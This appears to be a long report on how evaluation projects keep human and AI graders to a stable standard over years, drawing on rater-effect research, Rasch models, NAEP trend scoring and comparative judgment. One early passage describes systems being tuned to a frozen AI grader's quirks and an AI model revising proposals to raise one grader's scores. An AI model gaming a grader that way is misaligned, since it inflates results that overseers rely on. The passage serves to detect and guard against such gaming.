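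This is a problem for a project that freezes its grader to keep its standard constant. The grader will grade an old report as it always did, but its error rates on new reports may be different, and a trend in the scores would then mix real progress with a decline in the grader's accuracy. The size of the effect in other projects is uncertain, because Singh and colleagues studied fairly small graders on questions with one right answer. A large general-purpose model that grades from a written rubric may stay accurate for longer. A team needs human grades for each new version of its assistant, and those grades would show whether the frozen grader's error rates have changed.

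Retraining helped with new answers and did little harm to old ones. Graders trained on the stronger models' answers were up to 7.6 points more accurate on those answers than graders trained on the weaker models' answers. On the weaker models' answers, they ranged from 3.3 points less accurate to 2.1 points more accurate. This is encouraging for a team that wants to regrade old reports with a newer grader. But accuracy on old answers doesn't guarantee the same verdicts, so the team still has to regrade them instead of mixing the two graders' scores.

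Nearly all of these graders also did worse on questions that hadn't appeared in their training, by as much as 10.2 points. If a project replaces its questions every year to keep them secret, a specially trained grader could therefore do worse even if the systems stayed the same.

Finally, developers may tune their systems to a frozen grader's quirks. Zhang and Yang tested for this by having an AI model revise 40 proposals over six rounds, with feedback from one fixed grader. The proposals' scores rose by about 0.3 standard deviations. But when a grader from another family scored them, they did about as well as proposals given only general revision. The test could rule out an advantage of 0.26 standard deviations or more, but not a smaller one, which could build up over many releases.

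In that experiment, the revision was mild and nobody tried to exploit the grader. Deliberate tuning can have a much larger effect, as Clarke's team showed by designing a search system around AI grading. Developers who work with the same grader for three years have plenty of time to learn what it rewards, even if all they do is keep the changes that raise their scores. One precaution is to give developers a different grader for everyday work and use the frozen one only for the quarterly results.

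## Are people consistent enough to hold a standard?

Projects need human labels to check whether grades still mean the same thing, whether they keep their old AI grader or adopt a new one. This check only works if the labelers are consistent, and a century of research on exam marking suggests that they often aren't. If human judgment shifts as much as an AI grader's, a human standard offers little protection.

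### Rater effects

A rater effect is a pattern in someone's grades that comes from the rater instead of the work. The best known is severity. Homer (2022), in *Pass/fail decisions and standards*, analysed 442 sittings of a clinical exam for foreign-trained doctors who want to work in Britain's National Health Service. Differences between examiners explained 16% of the variation in the detailed marks at each station of the exam, and 8% of the variation in a single overall grade. The exam has 18 stations, so a generous examiner at one may offset a harsh examiner at another, which can't happen when only one person grades a research report.

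Some raters avoid the ends of the scale, a tendency called centrality. If a rater uses only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, an excellent system and a poor one will get similar scores.

Halo is the tendency for a rater's general impression to affect the marks on every criterion, so that a well-written report also gets good marks for its evidence. Sunkavalli measured it in two sets of school essays, as the correlation between a rater's marks on different criteria after allowing for the quality of the essay. It was 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters in one set, and 0.53 and 0.59 in the other. The AI graders' medians were lower, at 0.19 and 0.37. An earlier comparison in the same study had shown more halo in the AI graders, but it used different tests for people and AI, and Sunkavalli treats the question as unresolved. A team therefore can't rely on people to show less halo than AI graders.

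The order in which people assess work can also affect their scores. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) reviews three experiments on how doctors assess trainees. Assessors gave lower scores after seeing a strong performance and higher scores after a weak one. This contrast with earlier trainees accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, compared with 18% for differences in how strict the assessors were.

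Yeates and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real exam and didn't find it. The examiners had prompts written for each task and already knew the correct diagnosis, which may have made them less likely to compare each student with the previous one.

### Drift over a day and over several years

The same exam gives unusually good evidence of drift, because different examiners scored the same performances at different points. Examiners at Keele University's medical school scored videos of students mixed in with live performances. Some examiners saw a given video among their first eight performances, and others saw it later. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when examiners saw them early and 18.6 when they saw them later. The recorded performances hadn't changed, so the examiners had become stricter.

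The drop is about 6% of the scale, enough to fail a borderline student. But Yeates and colleagues found no steady decline when they analysed all the exam marks together, and they describe the effect as small.

The paper reviews two earlier studies that found scores drifting in opposite directions. In one, scores rose by 0.88% per station, or about 9% over a ten-station exam. In the other, they fell by 0.14% per station, which left the last group of students about 3% below the first. Both studies used only live performances, so the students' performance may have changed rather than the examiners' marking. If the direction does vary between exams, adding a fixed amount to the afternoon's marks can't correct for examiners' tiredness.

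A more direct test of consistency is to have people grade the same work twice. Some of the Keele examiners scored students live and later scored videos of the same performances, and there was no systematic difference between the two sets of marks. This is mildly reassuring about whether examiners stayed equally strict, but individual students' marks could still have changed, with rises and falls cancelling out.

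The most encouraging evidence for a project that runs for years comes from school testing in the United States. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) describes a study that compared raters' marks with expert marks on selected answers over three yearly rounds of a test used in several states. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. Raters became slightly stricter on short English answers, and on essays they became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others.

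In total, the drift changed students' final scores by less than one point, or under a quarter of one percent, on tests with a range of 432 to 582 points. Measurement Incorporated is a test-scoring company and was studying its own field, so it had an interest in a good result, although the study appeared in an academic journal.

*The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed the writing raters of a national exam in English as a foreign language from 2002 to 2014. It found that individual raters' severity and consistency were not stable, and that it was hard to predict from one year how a rater would mark in the next. The group was steadier than its individual members when the same raters returned, but less so when newcomers replaced many of them.

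The two results are compatible. In a large scoring programme, one rater becoming stricter can offset another becoming more lenient, so the average hardly changes. A team of three raters gets much less of this benefit, and if one leaves, it loses a third of the people who held its standard.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Exam researchers have a standard way to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work. The many-facet Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, treats each grade as the result of several influences ("facets") that add up:

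log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ(k)

P(k) is the probability that a rater gives grade k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the next grade down, so the left side is the log-odds of grade k over grade k − 1. On the right, θ is the quality of the output, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is the difficulty of the criterion, and τ(k) is the threshold for the step up to grade k. All four are on the same scale, measured in logits.

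Suppose that for a report and criterion, θ − δ − τ(k) comes to 0.5. Ana is a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5, so her log-odds are 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1, so she gives the higher of the two grades 73% of the time. Ben has a severity of +0.5, so his log-odds are 0 and he gives the same report the higher grade 50% of the time.

The model can estimate raters' severity only if they have graded some of the same work, or are connected through other raters whose grading overlaps with theirs. If Ana passes 80% of the reports she grades and Ben passes 60% of a different set, Ben may be stricter or his set may be worse.

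Now suppose they both grade the same 100 reports as pass or fail. Reports on which they agree don't show who is stricter. They disagree on 30, of which Ana alone passes 22 and Ben alone passes 8. Under the model, the expected ratio of these two numbers depends only on the difference in severity, because the quality of each report counts equally for both raters and cancels out:

22 / 8 ≈ e^(ρ(Ben) − ρ(Ana))

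The natural logarithm of 2.75 is about 1.0, so Ben is about one logit stricter. But with only 30 disagreements, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.8 logits.

A version of the model with separate thresholds for each rater can also detect centrality. Suppose a criterion is worth 0, 1 or 2 points and θ − ρ − δ is 0 for a report. A rater with thresholds at −0.5 and +0.5 gives the report 1 point 45% of the time. A rater with thresholds at −2 and +2 gives it 1 point 79% of the time, because a report must be much better or worse before this rater is likely to give it 2 or 0.

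### Correcting the labels behind an AI comparison

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied this version to ratings that OpenAI had collected for research on summarising text. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, each from 1 to 7. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly AI models, but also people and a simple rule that copied the article's first three sentences.

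The raw data were not very reliable. Where two raters had scored the same summary, weighted kappa ranged from 0.31 for coherence to 0.50 for accuracy. Kappa was low partly because most raters gave very high marks. Three raters were notably severe, and one of them, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale.

A model called T5 had the highest raw average score of the AI systems. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback scored higher than both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish conclude that some systems had looked good only because lenient raters had scored them.

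The study's findings about its raters are more convincing than its new ranking of the systems. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a rater who was equally harsh on every system would have lowered all their scores together. Harshness could change the ranking much only if raters were harsher on some systems than on others, which is hard to distinguish from thinking those systems were worse. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also had to fit the Rasch model separately for each system, because they couldn't estimate a joint version from the data. A Rasch scale has no natural zero, so comparing separate fits means assuming that the raters as a group were equally strict with every system. They call the study a proof of concept.

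### AI graders on a scale set by people

The same model can show where an AI grader falls among human raters. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) did this with a large collection of social media comments that 11,143 people had rated for hatefulness. Each person answered ten questions about a comment, from whether it was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide.

The researchers first used only the human answers to estimate how hateful each comment was and how hard each question was to endorse. They held those values fixed and then estimated the severity of nine AI graders, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 70 comments that had each received more than 200 human ratings. A severe rater here is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine were less severe than the median person, so they called comments hateful more readily. In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable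 ones tended to be more severe.

A single severity figure doesn't describe these graders well. Of the 90 combinations of grader and question, 30 differed significantly from what the grader's overall severity predicted. The AI graders were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. They seem to have read those questions more literally than people did.

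Reversing the order of the ten questions also changed how severely the four least capable graders judged. For one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half.

The AI graders agreed with each other fairly closely about violence, yet their thresholds for that question were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means that at least one answer was never the most likely for any comment, so the five-point scale didn't distinguish five levels. People had similar trouble with the question about genocide, and the makers of the collection had reduced it to two answers. Agreement figures wouldn't have revealed either problem.

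People, not AI systems, wrote the comments, and people disagree more about hatefulness than about most qualities a project would grade. So the exact severities won't carry over to research reports, but a team could use the same method on any collection that enough people have graded.

### Disagreement that isn't error

A Rasch model assumes that there is one quality to measure and that raters differ mainly in how they use the scale. If Ana cares most about whether a report is thorough and Ben cares most about whether a busy reader can use it, they may disagree constantly even though neither is stricter. Averaging their grades would give a standard that neither of them holds.

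In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate what raters notice from what they value. They asked seven people to choose the better of two AI responses and to compare the responses on particular qualities, such as which was more specific. On 21 cases that had divided AI graders, pairs of raters agreed on 92.8% of the comparisons of particular qualities but only 57.6% of the overall choices, where guessing would give about 50%. The raters saw nearly the same differences between the responses but disagreed about which mattered.

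This small, hand-picked set of cases shows that such disagreement exists, but not how common it is. The researchers found the same pattern on a much larger scale among AI graders. Even when two graders chose different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the qualities, but only 64.2% of the time on factual accuracy. When two graders disagree about whether a statement is true, at least one of them is wrong, regardless of their values.

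A team can learn why raters disagree by asking them for a verdict on each criterion as well as an overall grade. If they disagree about whether a source supports a claim, somebody should read the source. If they agree on every criterion but still differ overall, more training may not help, and the person responsible for the project has to decide how much each criterion counts.

Even a single criterion sometimes has more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, point out that evaluators usually combine several human ratings into one "gold" label per item, although the criteria may allow several valid readings. "Claims are adequately supported" could mean one good source for each claim or two independent ones. An AI grader or a person who reads it the second way will look wrong when compared with raters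 who read it the first way.

### Criteria that change as raters see more work

Raters can also change their criteria as they grade. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine people who build products with language models as they wrote criteria and graded outputs, and named this problem "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what those criteria should be partly by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on which outputs people had seen, so it may not be possible to write a perfect rubric in advance.

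Suppose that in the second year, a rater finds a report that relies on a retracted study. The rubric doesn't mention retractions, but the raters agree that this should fail a report and add it to the list. If 5% of reports have this fault and would otherwise pass, the pass rate falls by five percentage points from one quarter to the next, although the assistant hasn't changed. The new standard is better, but it would be a mistake to plot the two quarters on the same line of a graph, because they were graded by different standards.

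This kind of drift differs from tiredness because the later grades may be more valid. Forbidding any changes would keep earlier and later grades comparable, but it would also preserve a known fault.

The work of Cao and colleagues suggests a fix that takes less work than grading everything again. They kept 21 AI graders' verdicts on individual qualities fixed and learned new weights for those qualities from reference labels. Average agreement with the labels on other items rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 graders improved. On three of the sets they tested, 128 to 256 labels were enough for most of the gain.

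If a team has stored its raters' verdicts on each criterion, it can likewise recompute old scores when it changes the weights. If it adds a criterion, such as the one about retractions, raters need to check the old reports only for that criterion. If the team has stored only overall grades, raters would have to regrade the old reports in full after either change.

### When raters follow the AI's verdict

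Human labels are a useful check on an AI grader because people reach them independently. They lose that value if raters simply approve the grader's verdicts, which Dietz and colleagues call the "rubber-stamp effect". This can happen openly, when the grading software shows a suggested verdict, or privately, when a rater pastes a long report into a chatbot and asks for a verdict.

The damage is easy to miss because the usual measures improve. In the earlier calibration example, raters passed 180 of 200 reports, and the corrected pass rate for the quarter was 91%. The AI grader agreed with the raters on 88% of reports. It wrongly failed 18 and wrongly passed 6.

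Now suppose the raters see the AI grader's verdict first and adopt it in half of the cases where they would have disagreed. They fail 9 of the 18 good reports that the AI grader failed and pass 3 of the 6 bad ones that it passed, so they pass 174 in total, or 87%. The correction shrinks from six points to three, and the estimate for the quarter falls to 88%. Agreement with the AI grader rises to 94%, which makes the estimate look better supported even though it is less accurate.

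If the raters had always deferred to the AI, agreement would have been 100% and the correction zero. Two raters who consult the same chatbot will also agree more with each other, so comparing raters won't expose the problem. The labels may also change when the AI company updates its model, so data meant to detect instability in AI graders would share that instability.

A team can test for this by hiding the AI grader's verdicts on a random half of the items and comparing agreement in the two halves. The team would need about 350 items in each half to reliably detect a rise from 88% to 94%. The test works only for verdicts shown in the team's own software, so it can't reveal private use of a chatbot, which would affect both halves.

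### Is human inconsistency easier to correct?

Trained people are fairly consistent in the average marks they give. Sunkavalli compared AI graders with two human raters on each of four sets of English school essays. The two human averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the scale, while the averages of 11 AI graders were spread over 15% to 33% of it. A range across 11 graders will naturally be wider than a gap between two, but a fairer measure of spread was still 8 to 15 times as large for the AI graders. However, if each human average combines marks from many raters, their differences would largely cancel out, and individual people may vary more than these figures suggest.

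The difference had serious effects at a pass mark. On one set of essays, the typical uncorrected AI grader failed an essay that the second human rater had passed in 66% of all cases, while the first human rater did so in 4%. Most of that gap comes from the AI graders' severity, which a team can reduce with human-marked examples. But the AI graders also made larger errors on individual essays. On three of the four sets, even the best of them did no better against the human marks than one trained rater did against the other.

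Inconsistency is easier to detect in AI graders than in people. An AI grader can rescore 200 old reports in minutes, with no memory of its previous answers. People who regrade old work may recognise it or get bored, and their time is expensive.

Averaging reduces inconsistency more for human raters than for AI graders. If people's severities are independent, a panel of four has half the typical severity error of one person. AI graders share so many errors that Kohli's nine graders counted as about two independent votes.

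Averaging doesn't help if all the raters become stricter or more lenient together, and neither does the Rasch model. If every rater's severity and the quality of every new report both rise by 1, the formula gives the same probabilities. The model therefore can't distinguish better reports graded by stricter raters from no change at all. Distinguishing them requires mixing old reports with known grades in with the new ones. An AI grader needs the same kind of fixed reference, so people have no advantage here.

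A team also can't find where people are inconsistent by looking at where AI graders are, or the reverse. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate Rasch models to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and to ratings from 17 fairly small AI models. They then looked at where the ratings departed most from what each Rasch model predicted. People had more trouble judging coherence, and the AI graders had more trouble judging whether a summary matched its source.

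In a comparison limited to expert raters and the larger AI models, the correlation between the two groups was 0.69 for their estimates of quality but only 0.09 for which items they found difficult. Sending people only the reports that AI graders disagree on would therefore miss many that people find hard.

Undetected noise in human labels can distort both evaluations of AI graders and research that uses AI labels. Hardy's *All that Glitters* studied ratings of classroom teaching on which even experts had very low reliability. It found that standard measures can hide poor labels and make it hard to judge the AI graders compared with them. *Correcting Toward the Wrong Target* (2025) considers researchers who use AI labels to study the relationship between two variables. If they correct those labels towards noisy human ones, they will underestimate its strength.

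Several trained raters can probably hold a standard well enough to track an average over several years if they grade some of the same reports, don't see an AI verdict, and periodically regrade old reports whose reference grades are fixed. The evidence is much weaker for decisions about single reports near the pass mark. A project with only one rater is in an even weaker position, because its data can't separate the rater's severity from the quality of the work.

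## How a project keeps its raters to the same standard for years

School testing programs have long worked to keep changing groups of raters to one standard. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American students and compares results across years, so an answer should get the same score no matter who reads it or when. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs NAEP, lists 128 scorers for the 2022 mathematics test alone. The team that grades an AI assistant's research reports has only three raters, Ana, Ben and Carla, but it can adapt most of NAEP's procedures. Suppose they give each report an overall grade from 1 to 5, with 3 as the lowest pass.

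### A written standard with graded examples

Testing programmes attach graded examples, or exemplars, to their rubrics because raters can read the same wording differently. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from the American testing organisation ETS, treats these examples as the link between a rubric and how raters apply it to real answers. Several experts should agree on each example's score.

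The most useful example reports are close to the boundary between two grades. A five-point scale has four boundaries, so the team would need 16 examples to have two just above and two just below each one. Each example needs a written reason for its grade. The most important examples are the best reports that fail and the worst that pass. The examples should also vary in style, or raters may learn to judge reports by features such as the number of headings. ETS recommends including unusual cases too, with instructions on how to score them or when to pass them to a more experienced rater.

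NAEP's staff choose their examples from about 200 student answers to each question. They revise the scoring guide during a pilot and finalise it before the first real use. According to NCES's *NAEP Item Scoring Process*, they rarely change it after that. The team could likewise revise its standard during a pilot, then give it a version number and a date. It should store the standard with everything the raters used to learn it. NCES's *Archiving Scoring Materials* lists guides, examples, practice sets and qualifying tests among the materials staff keep for the next assessment.

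### Training and a qualifying test

NAEP's trainers go through the guide and the examples, then have scorers grade practice answers and discuss them. For harder questions, scorers also have to pass a test. NCES's *Qualifying Sets* describes two sets of 10 to 12 answers, which cover every score and may include strong and weak examples of the same score. Scorers must match the experts exactly on 90% of the answers if the question has two score levels, 80% if it has three, and 70% if it has more. Those who fail may get more training, work on probation or leave the team.

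A 10-report test can't reliably screen out weak raters. If the pass mark is 70%, a rater who would match the experts only 60% of the time in the long run has a 38% chance of passing on one attempt and a 62% chance of passing at least once in two. With 40 reports, the chance of passing on one attempt falls to about 13%. Few small teams can get experts to grade 40 reports for a test, so it may be more practical to keep the test short and watch new raters closely in their first weeks.

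Raters also need to retake the qualifying test periodically. *Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, 2010) describes programmes in which raters have to qualify again at the start of every shift. A team that grades once a quarter could repeat the test each time.

### Control items hidden in the workload

Raters may take more care over a test than over ordinary work, so testing programmes hide answers with known scores among the others. In one programme described by ETS, where experienced raters scored every day, about one answer in 20 had a known score, and each scoring leader supervised 12 raters. Another programme used human raters only once a year. There, one answer in 10 had a known score, and each leader supervised six raters.

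These rates work less well for a small team. If three raters share 100 reports a quarter and one in ten is a control, each rater sees only three or four controls. It would be better for all three to grade the same 10 controls, which means 30 extra gradings. After a year, each rater would have graded 40 controls. If a rater matched the experts on 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 12 points either way, so the team could detect a serious problem but not a slight one. The team also needs new controls every quarter, because people remember long reports.

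When many raters disagree with a control's reference score, that score may be wrong. In one ETS programme, staff reviewed any control that fewer than 60% of raters scored correctly. They removed it if the experts had made a mistake. If it was too close to the boundary between two scores, they sometimes used it for training instead.

NAEP's supervisors also reread a sample of finished work. NCES advises them to stop the scoring when several scorers need the same correction and to deal with the problem as a group.

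### Double grading and precedents

Controls are normally clear examples of a score, so raters can do well on them and still disagree about close cases. A random sample of double-graded work includes those cases. NAEP double-scores at least 25% of answers in its national samples and 5% in its much larger state samples. The reports team might double-grade 25 of its 100 reports. McClellan points out that two raters can agree and both be wrong, so a programme also needs controls.

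How much raters should agree depends on the task. NCES expects nearly 100% agreement on a simple two-point mathematics question, but accepts 60% on a complex six-point writing task. Grading a research report is much more like the writing task.

When two raters disagree, a senior rater can settle the grade. However, Measurement Incorporated's *The Quest for Consistency* warns that scores become less comparable if only some answers get this extra review. Suppose raters wrongly fail 8 reports in 100. If the team double-grades 25 of the 100, the senior rater will correct about two of the wrong grades. If it double-grades 50 the next year, the senior rater will correct about four, and the pass rate will rise by about two points although the assistant hasn't improved. The team can avoid this by basing published results only on first grades, or by double-grading everything, as long as it follows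 the same rule throughout.

Rulings from adjudication can also guide later raters. NCES has trainers and supervisors keep notes on all scoring decisions, and staff update the training documents after each assessment so that later trainers know how earlier ones handled a problem. Suppose a report supports a claim about a drug trial by citing the company's press release. Ana accepts the source and Ben doesn't. The senior rater decides that a press release isn't enough when the full results are available, and records the ruling with the date, the version of the standard, both verdicts and the reason. A rater who meets the same problem two years later can look up the ruling.

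A series of sensible rulings can still change the standard. Before recording a ruling, the senior rater should check whether it contradicts grades the team has already given. For example, if the team has been passing reports that rely on press releases, a ruling that such reports fail changes the standard and belongs in a new version.

### When a rater leaves

New raters are a predictable source of drift. One ETS programme normally reviewed its whole group of raters every month, and more often when many new ones joined. A small team should try to replace one person at a time, and have the departing and new raters independently grade some of the same reports.

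Say Carla is leaving and Dana is replacing her. They both grade the same 50 reports in Carla's last quarter. If the differences between their grades have a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the team can estimate how much stricter one is than the other to within about 0.23 points. It can then retrain Dana or adjust for the difference with a Rasch model.

But if Carla has drifted over two years, training Dana to match her will preserve the drift. Errors also build up when a team compares each rater only with the previous one. If each handover has a margin of error of 0.23 points, the margin between the first rater and the last is about 0.4 points after three handovers. Dana should therefore also grade some reports from the first quarter, so that the team can compare her directly with the original standard.

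### Keeping AI verdicts out of sight

ETS advises programmes to give raters as little information as possible beyond the answer itself. For this team, that means hiding each report's date, the version of the assistant that wrote it, the AI grader's verdict and other raters' opinions. The grading software should lock a rater's grade before any discussion begins. AI can still help without showing raters a verdict. Williamson mentions using it to identify unusual answers, which the team could send to its most experienced rater.

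The team also needs a clear rule about chatbots. A rater might reasonably use one to translate a foreign source, but not to ask whether a report should pass. Hidden controls can help detect raters who break this rule. Over a year, the team could include 20 controls that its AI grader gets wrong and 20 of similar difficulty that it gets right. A rater who works independently should do about equally well on both sets. A rater who gets 18 right in the set the AI grader gets right, but only 8 in the other, may be following an AI.

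This check can work even if the rater uses a different chatbot, because AI models share many of their mistakes. Matching the difficulty is the hard part, because a report that misleads an AI grader may mislead people too. A large gap is therefore a reason to talk to the rater, but not proof of cheating.

### Blind re-grading of old work

A whole team of raters can slowly become stricter even when controls, double grading and handovers all look fine. Testing programmes check for this with trend scoring, in which current raters rescore answers from an earlier year without knowing which ones are old. McClellan considers it particularly useful when the group of raters has changed.

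NAEP's scorers must meet its criteria on old answers before they start on new ones, and keep meeting them as they work. NCES's *Score the Assessment*, updated in 2022, still lists trend scoring as the last of five stages. Years can pass between scorings. NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* covers reading answers from 2012 that NAEP rescored in 2020.

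Agreement with the old scores can be very high. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items* reports an international average of 97% for fourth-grade mathematics. For an international reading test, PIRLS (2023) reports averages of 97% in Bulgaria and 93% in Australia, although agreement on one question in Australia was only 69%. Children's answers to set questions are much easier to score consistently than research reports, so the team shouldn't expect figures this high. By NCES's fairer benchmark, agreement across years should be about as high as agreement between two raters was in the earlier year.

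Agreement alone doesn't reveal drift. Suppose raters regrade old reports and give 60% of them the same grade as before. If half of the remaining grades go up by a point and half go down by a point, the average stays the same. If all the remaining grades go down by a point, the average falls by 0.4 points.

For example, suppose 100 reports averaged 3.4 two years ago, and 100 reports from the latest version of the assistant average 3.5. It seems to have improved by only 0.1. The team mixes the old reports with the new ones, and the raters, who don't know which are which, give the old ones an average of 3.1. The old reports haven't changed, so the raters have become 0.3 points stricter. By today's standard, the assistant has gone from 3.1 to 3.5:

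improvement = 3.5 − 3.1 = 0.4

The new reports would have averaged about 3.8 by the standard of two years ago, assuming that the raters are stricter by the same amount on new reports as on old ones.

### How many old reports to re-grade

NCES's *t statistics* gives the formula for the uncertainty. For each old report, the team subtracts the old grade from the new one, then calculates

standard error = (standard deviation of the differences) / √(number of reports)

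A standard deviation of 0.8 is about what the team would find if half the reports kept their grade and most of the others moved by one point. It gives these margins:

| Old reports re-graded | 95% margin on the change in severity |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±0.33 |
| 50 | ±0.23 |
| 100 | ±0.16 |
| 250 | ±0.10 |

So 100 reports are enough to show that a change of 0.3 is real, but 25 are not. The assistant's improvement is less certain than the change in severity, because each set of 100 reports is only a sample of what the assistant can write. If grades within each set have a standard deviation of 1, the improvement of 0.4 has a margin of error of about 0.28, so it could be from about 0.1 to 0.7. To narrow that range much, the team would have to grade more new reports as well as more old ones.

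NAEP's rule for stopping is deliberately cautious. NCES divides the average difference by its standard error and asks raters to stop if the result is below −1.5 or above 1.5. With 100 reports and a standard error of 0.08, raters would stop if the average moved by more than 0.12 points. NCES puts the false alarm rate at about 15%, which seems reasonable when a false alarm leads only to a discussion and a missed change can spoil a comparison between years.

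### False drift from the choice of reports

*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that if the team re-grades equal numbers of good and bad reports so that it can check both, raters can appear to have drifted when they haven't.

Re-grading equal numbers of old passes and failures can make raters seem much more lenient even when their standard hasn't changed. Suppose the team passed 900 of 1,000 old reports and failed 100, and some of those grades were close calls. Other raters grading the same reports that week would have passed 40 of the 100 failures and failed 40 of the 900 passes, leaving the pass rate at 90%. Two years later, with the same standard, the team re-grades 50 of the old passes and 50 of the old failures. About 48 of the passes and 20 of the failures now pass, so the pass rate for these 100 reports rises from 50% to 68%.

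The team's selection method favored reports that had been graded too harshly by chance, so on average those reports received better grades the next time. In a sample with the original proportions, 90 passes and 10 failures, about as many reports change from pass to fail as from fail to pass, and the pass rate stays at about 90%.

Donoghue and Sgammato simulated samples of 50 to 1,000 answers. The usual tests produced about the right number of false alarms when the samples kept the original proportions of scores, but far too many when the samples had equal numbers at each score. A team that needs extra bad reports in its sample can compare the new grades with second grades from the original year. In the example, 40% of failed reports passed on a second reading at the time, so 40% passing now is no sign of drift. This method worked with every kind of sample, although it was weaker at detecting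 moderate changes with only 50 answers.

A rule in ETS's guidance may flag a question even when raters' standards haven't changed. One programme rescored 2,000 old answers a year, with at least 25 at each score, and flagged a question if the average for any group of answers with the same original score moved by 0.25 points. But an answer that originally got the lowest score, 1, can only stay there or go up. If 30% of the answers that first scored 1 got a 2 from a second rater, that group's average would be 1.3 without any drift, and the programme would flag the question.

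### What re-grading can't show

Trend scoring compares current raters with earlier raters, who may have been wrong. If the old reports now get lower grades, current raters may be noticing mistakes that the first group missed.

The check also depends on raters not recognising old work. They may recognise an old report by its formatting or its latest source. A claim that was correct when the assistant wrote it may also have become false since. The team can standardise the formatting and tell raters to judge every report by what was known on its date. It can also ask them afterwards to guess which reports were old, and if they guess much better than chance, the re-grading wasn't blind.

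Re-grading old reports also can't show how raters handle problems that appear only in new ones. If the latest version writes reports three times as long and tired raters skim them, re-grading short reports from the first year won't reveal the skimming.

When a team finds drift, it can retrain the raters, as NAEP does, or adjust the scores. *A cautionary note on IRT-based linking of tests with polytomous items* (Tate, 1999) argued that the usual ways of comparing years, which come from multiple-choice tests, need changing for questions with several score levels. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* applied this approach to a statewide test, using re-scored first-year answers to adjust the second year's results for a change in raters' severity. Retraining is better if the team notices the problem early, because an adjustment can correct an average without correcting the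 grades of individual reports.

### Comparative judgment

Raters' severity matters much less if they never have to give a grade. In comparative judgment, a rater decides which of two pieces of work is better, and a strict rater and a lenient one can easily make the same choice. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* contrasts this with the traditional method, in which a rater assigns each piece to a rubric category. The company has used comparative judgment to assess school writing for ten years.

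A statistical model turns the choices into a scale. A common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Gray, Rahat and colleagues, in *A Bayesian active learning approach to comparative judgement within education assessment*, describe among the existing methods. If two reports have qualities a and b, the chance that raters prefer the first is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A report that wins 65% of its comparisons with another is about 0.6 units higher on the model's scale. The model uses only the differences between reports, so the team can't measure progress if raters compare this year's reports only with each other. The team has to mix in old reports, keep their positions on the scale fixed, and measure the new ones against them. It also has to include reports at the pass mark, because a ranking alone doesn't show which reports are good enough.

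*Comparative Judgement*, by the English exam board AQA, explains that many examiners judge each piece, so one bad decision matters less. It cites a review that found reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than examiners usually achieve with a mark scheme. Raters' preferences can still drift. If they all come to value short reports more, short reports will move up the scale no matter how consistent the raters are.

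The other drawback is the amount of reading. If each of 100 reports appears in 10 comparisons, raters have to make 500 comparisons, which takes 1,000 readings. That may be manageable for short school essays, but not for long research reports.

### A year of AI judges at No More Marking

No More Marking has reduced this work by having AI make 90% of the comparisons. People make the other 10%, and each piece of writing is still in at least two human comparisons. The company reports in *Updates from our AI assessment projects* that it has used this system on more than 200,000 pieces.

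Christodoulou and Wheadon's *The black box of AI assessment* reviews the first year. In creative writing, two people choose the same piece about 85% of the time, and the AI judges agree with people 82% to 83% of the time. The AI judges agree with each other more than people agree with each other. When the company divided schools between human and AI judges, pupils' results correlated about as well from one session to the next in both groups. In an Australian assessment, the AI judges' results also showed children's writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as researchers expect.

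These results are encouraging, though Christodoulou and Wheadon help run the company that sells the system. An earlier trial found a larger gap. The AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions, while No More Marking reports that people agreed with each other 87% of the time on the previous assessment.

The way the company measures agreement may also favour the AI. No More Marking explains that a human decision counts as agreement if the chosen piece ends up higher on a scale based mostly on AI judgments. That scale averages many decisions, so it contains less random error than a single AI decision. The greater agreement among AI judges could also come partly from shared mistakes.

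Christodoulou examines the largest disagreements after each assessment and finds that most come from human errors, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. If that is typical, the AI judges are better than their raw agreement with humans suggests. The company still lists unusual answers, attempts to trick the AI, and effects on teaching as problems to work on.

A project that copied this system should have people make some of the comparisons between old and new work, in case it has to replace the AI model.

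### Changing the standard on purpose

Sometimes the standard ought to change. McClellan gives the example of Pluto, where a new definition of a planet can make a correct answer wrong. Experts then have to decide whether the question still belongs in comparisons over time. Such a change and drift both lower the grades of old work in a re-grading exercise, so the project can tell them apart only if it has a record of the decision.

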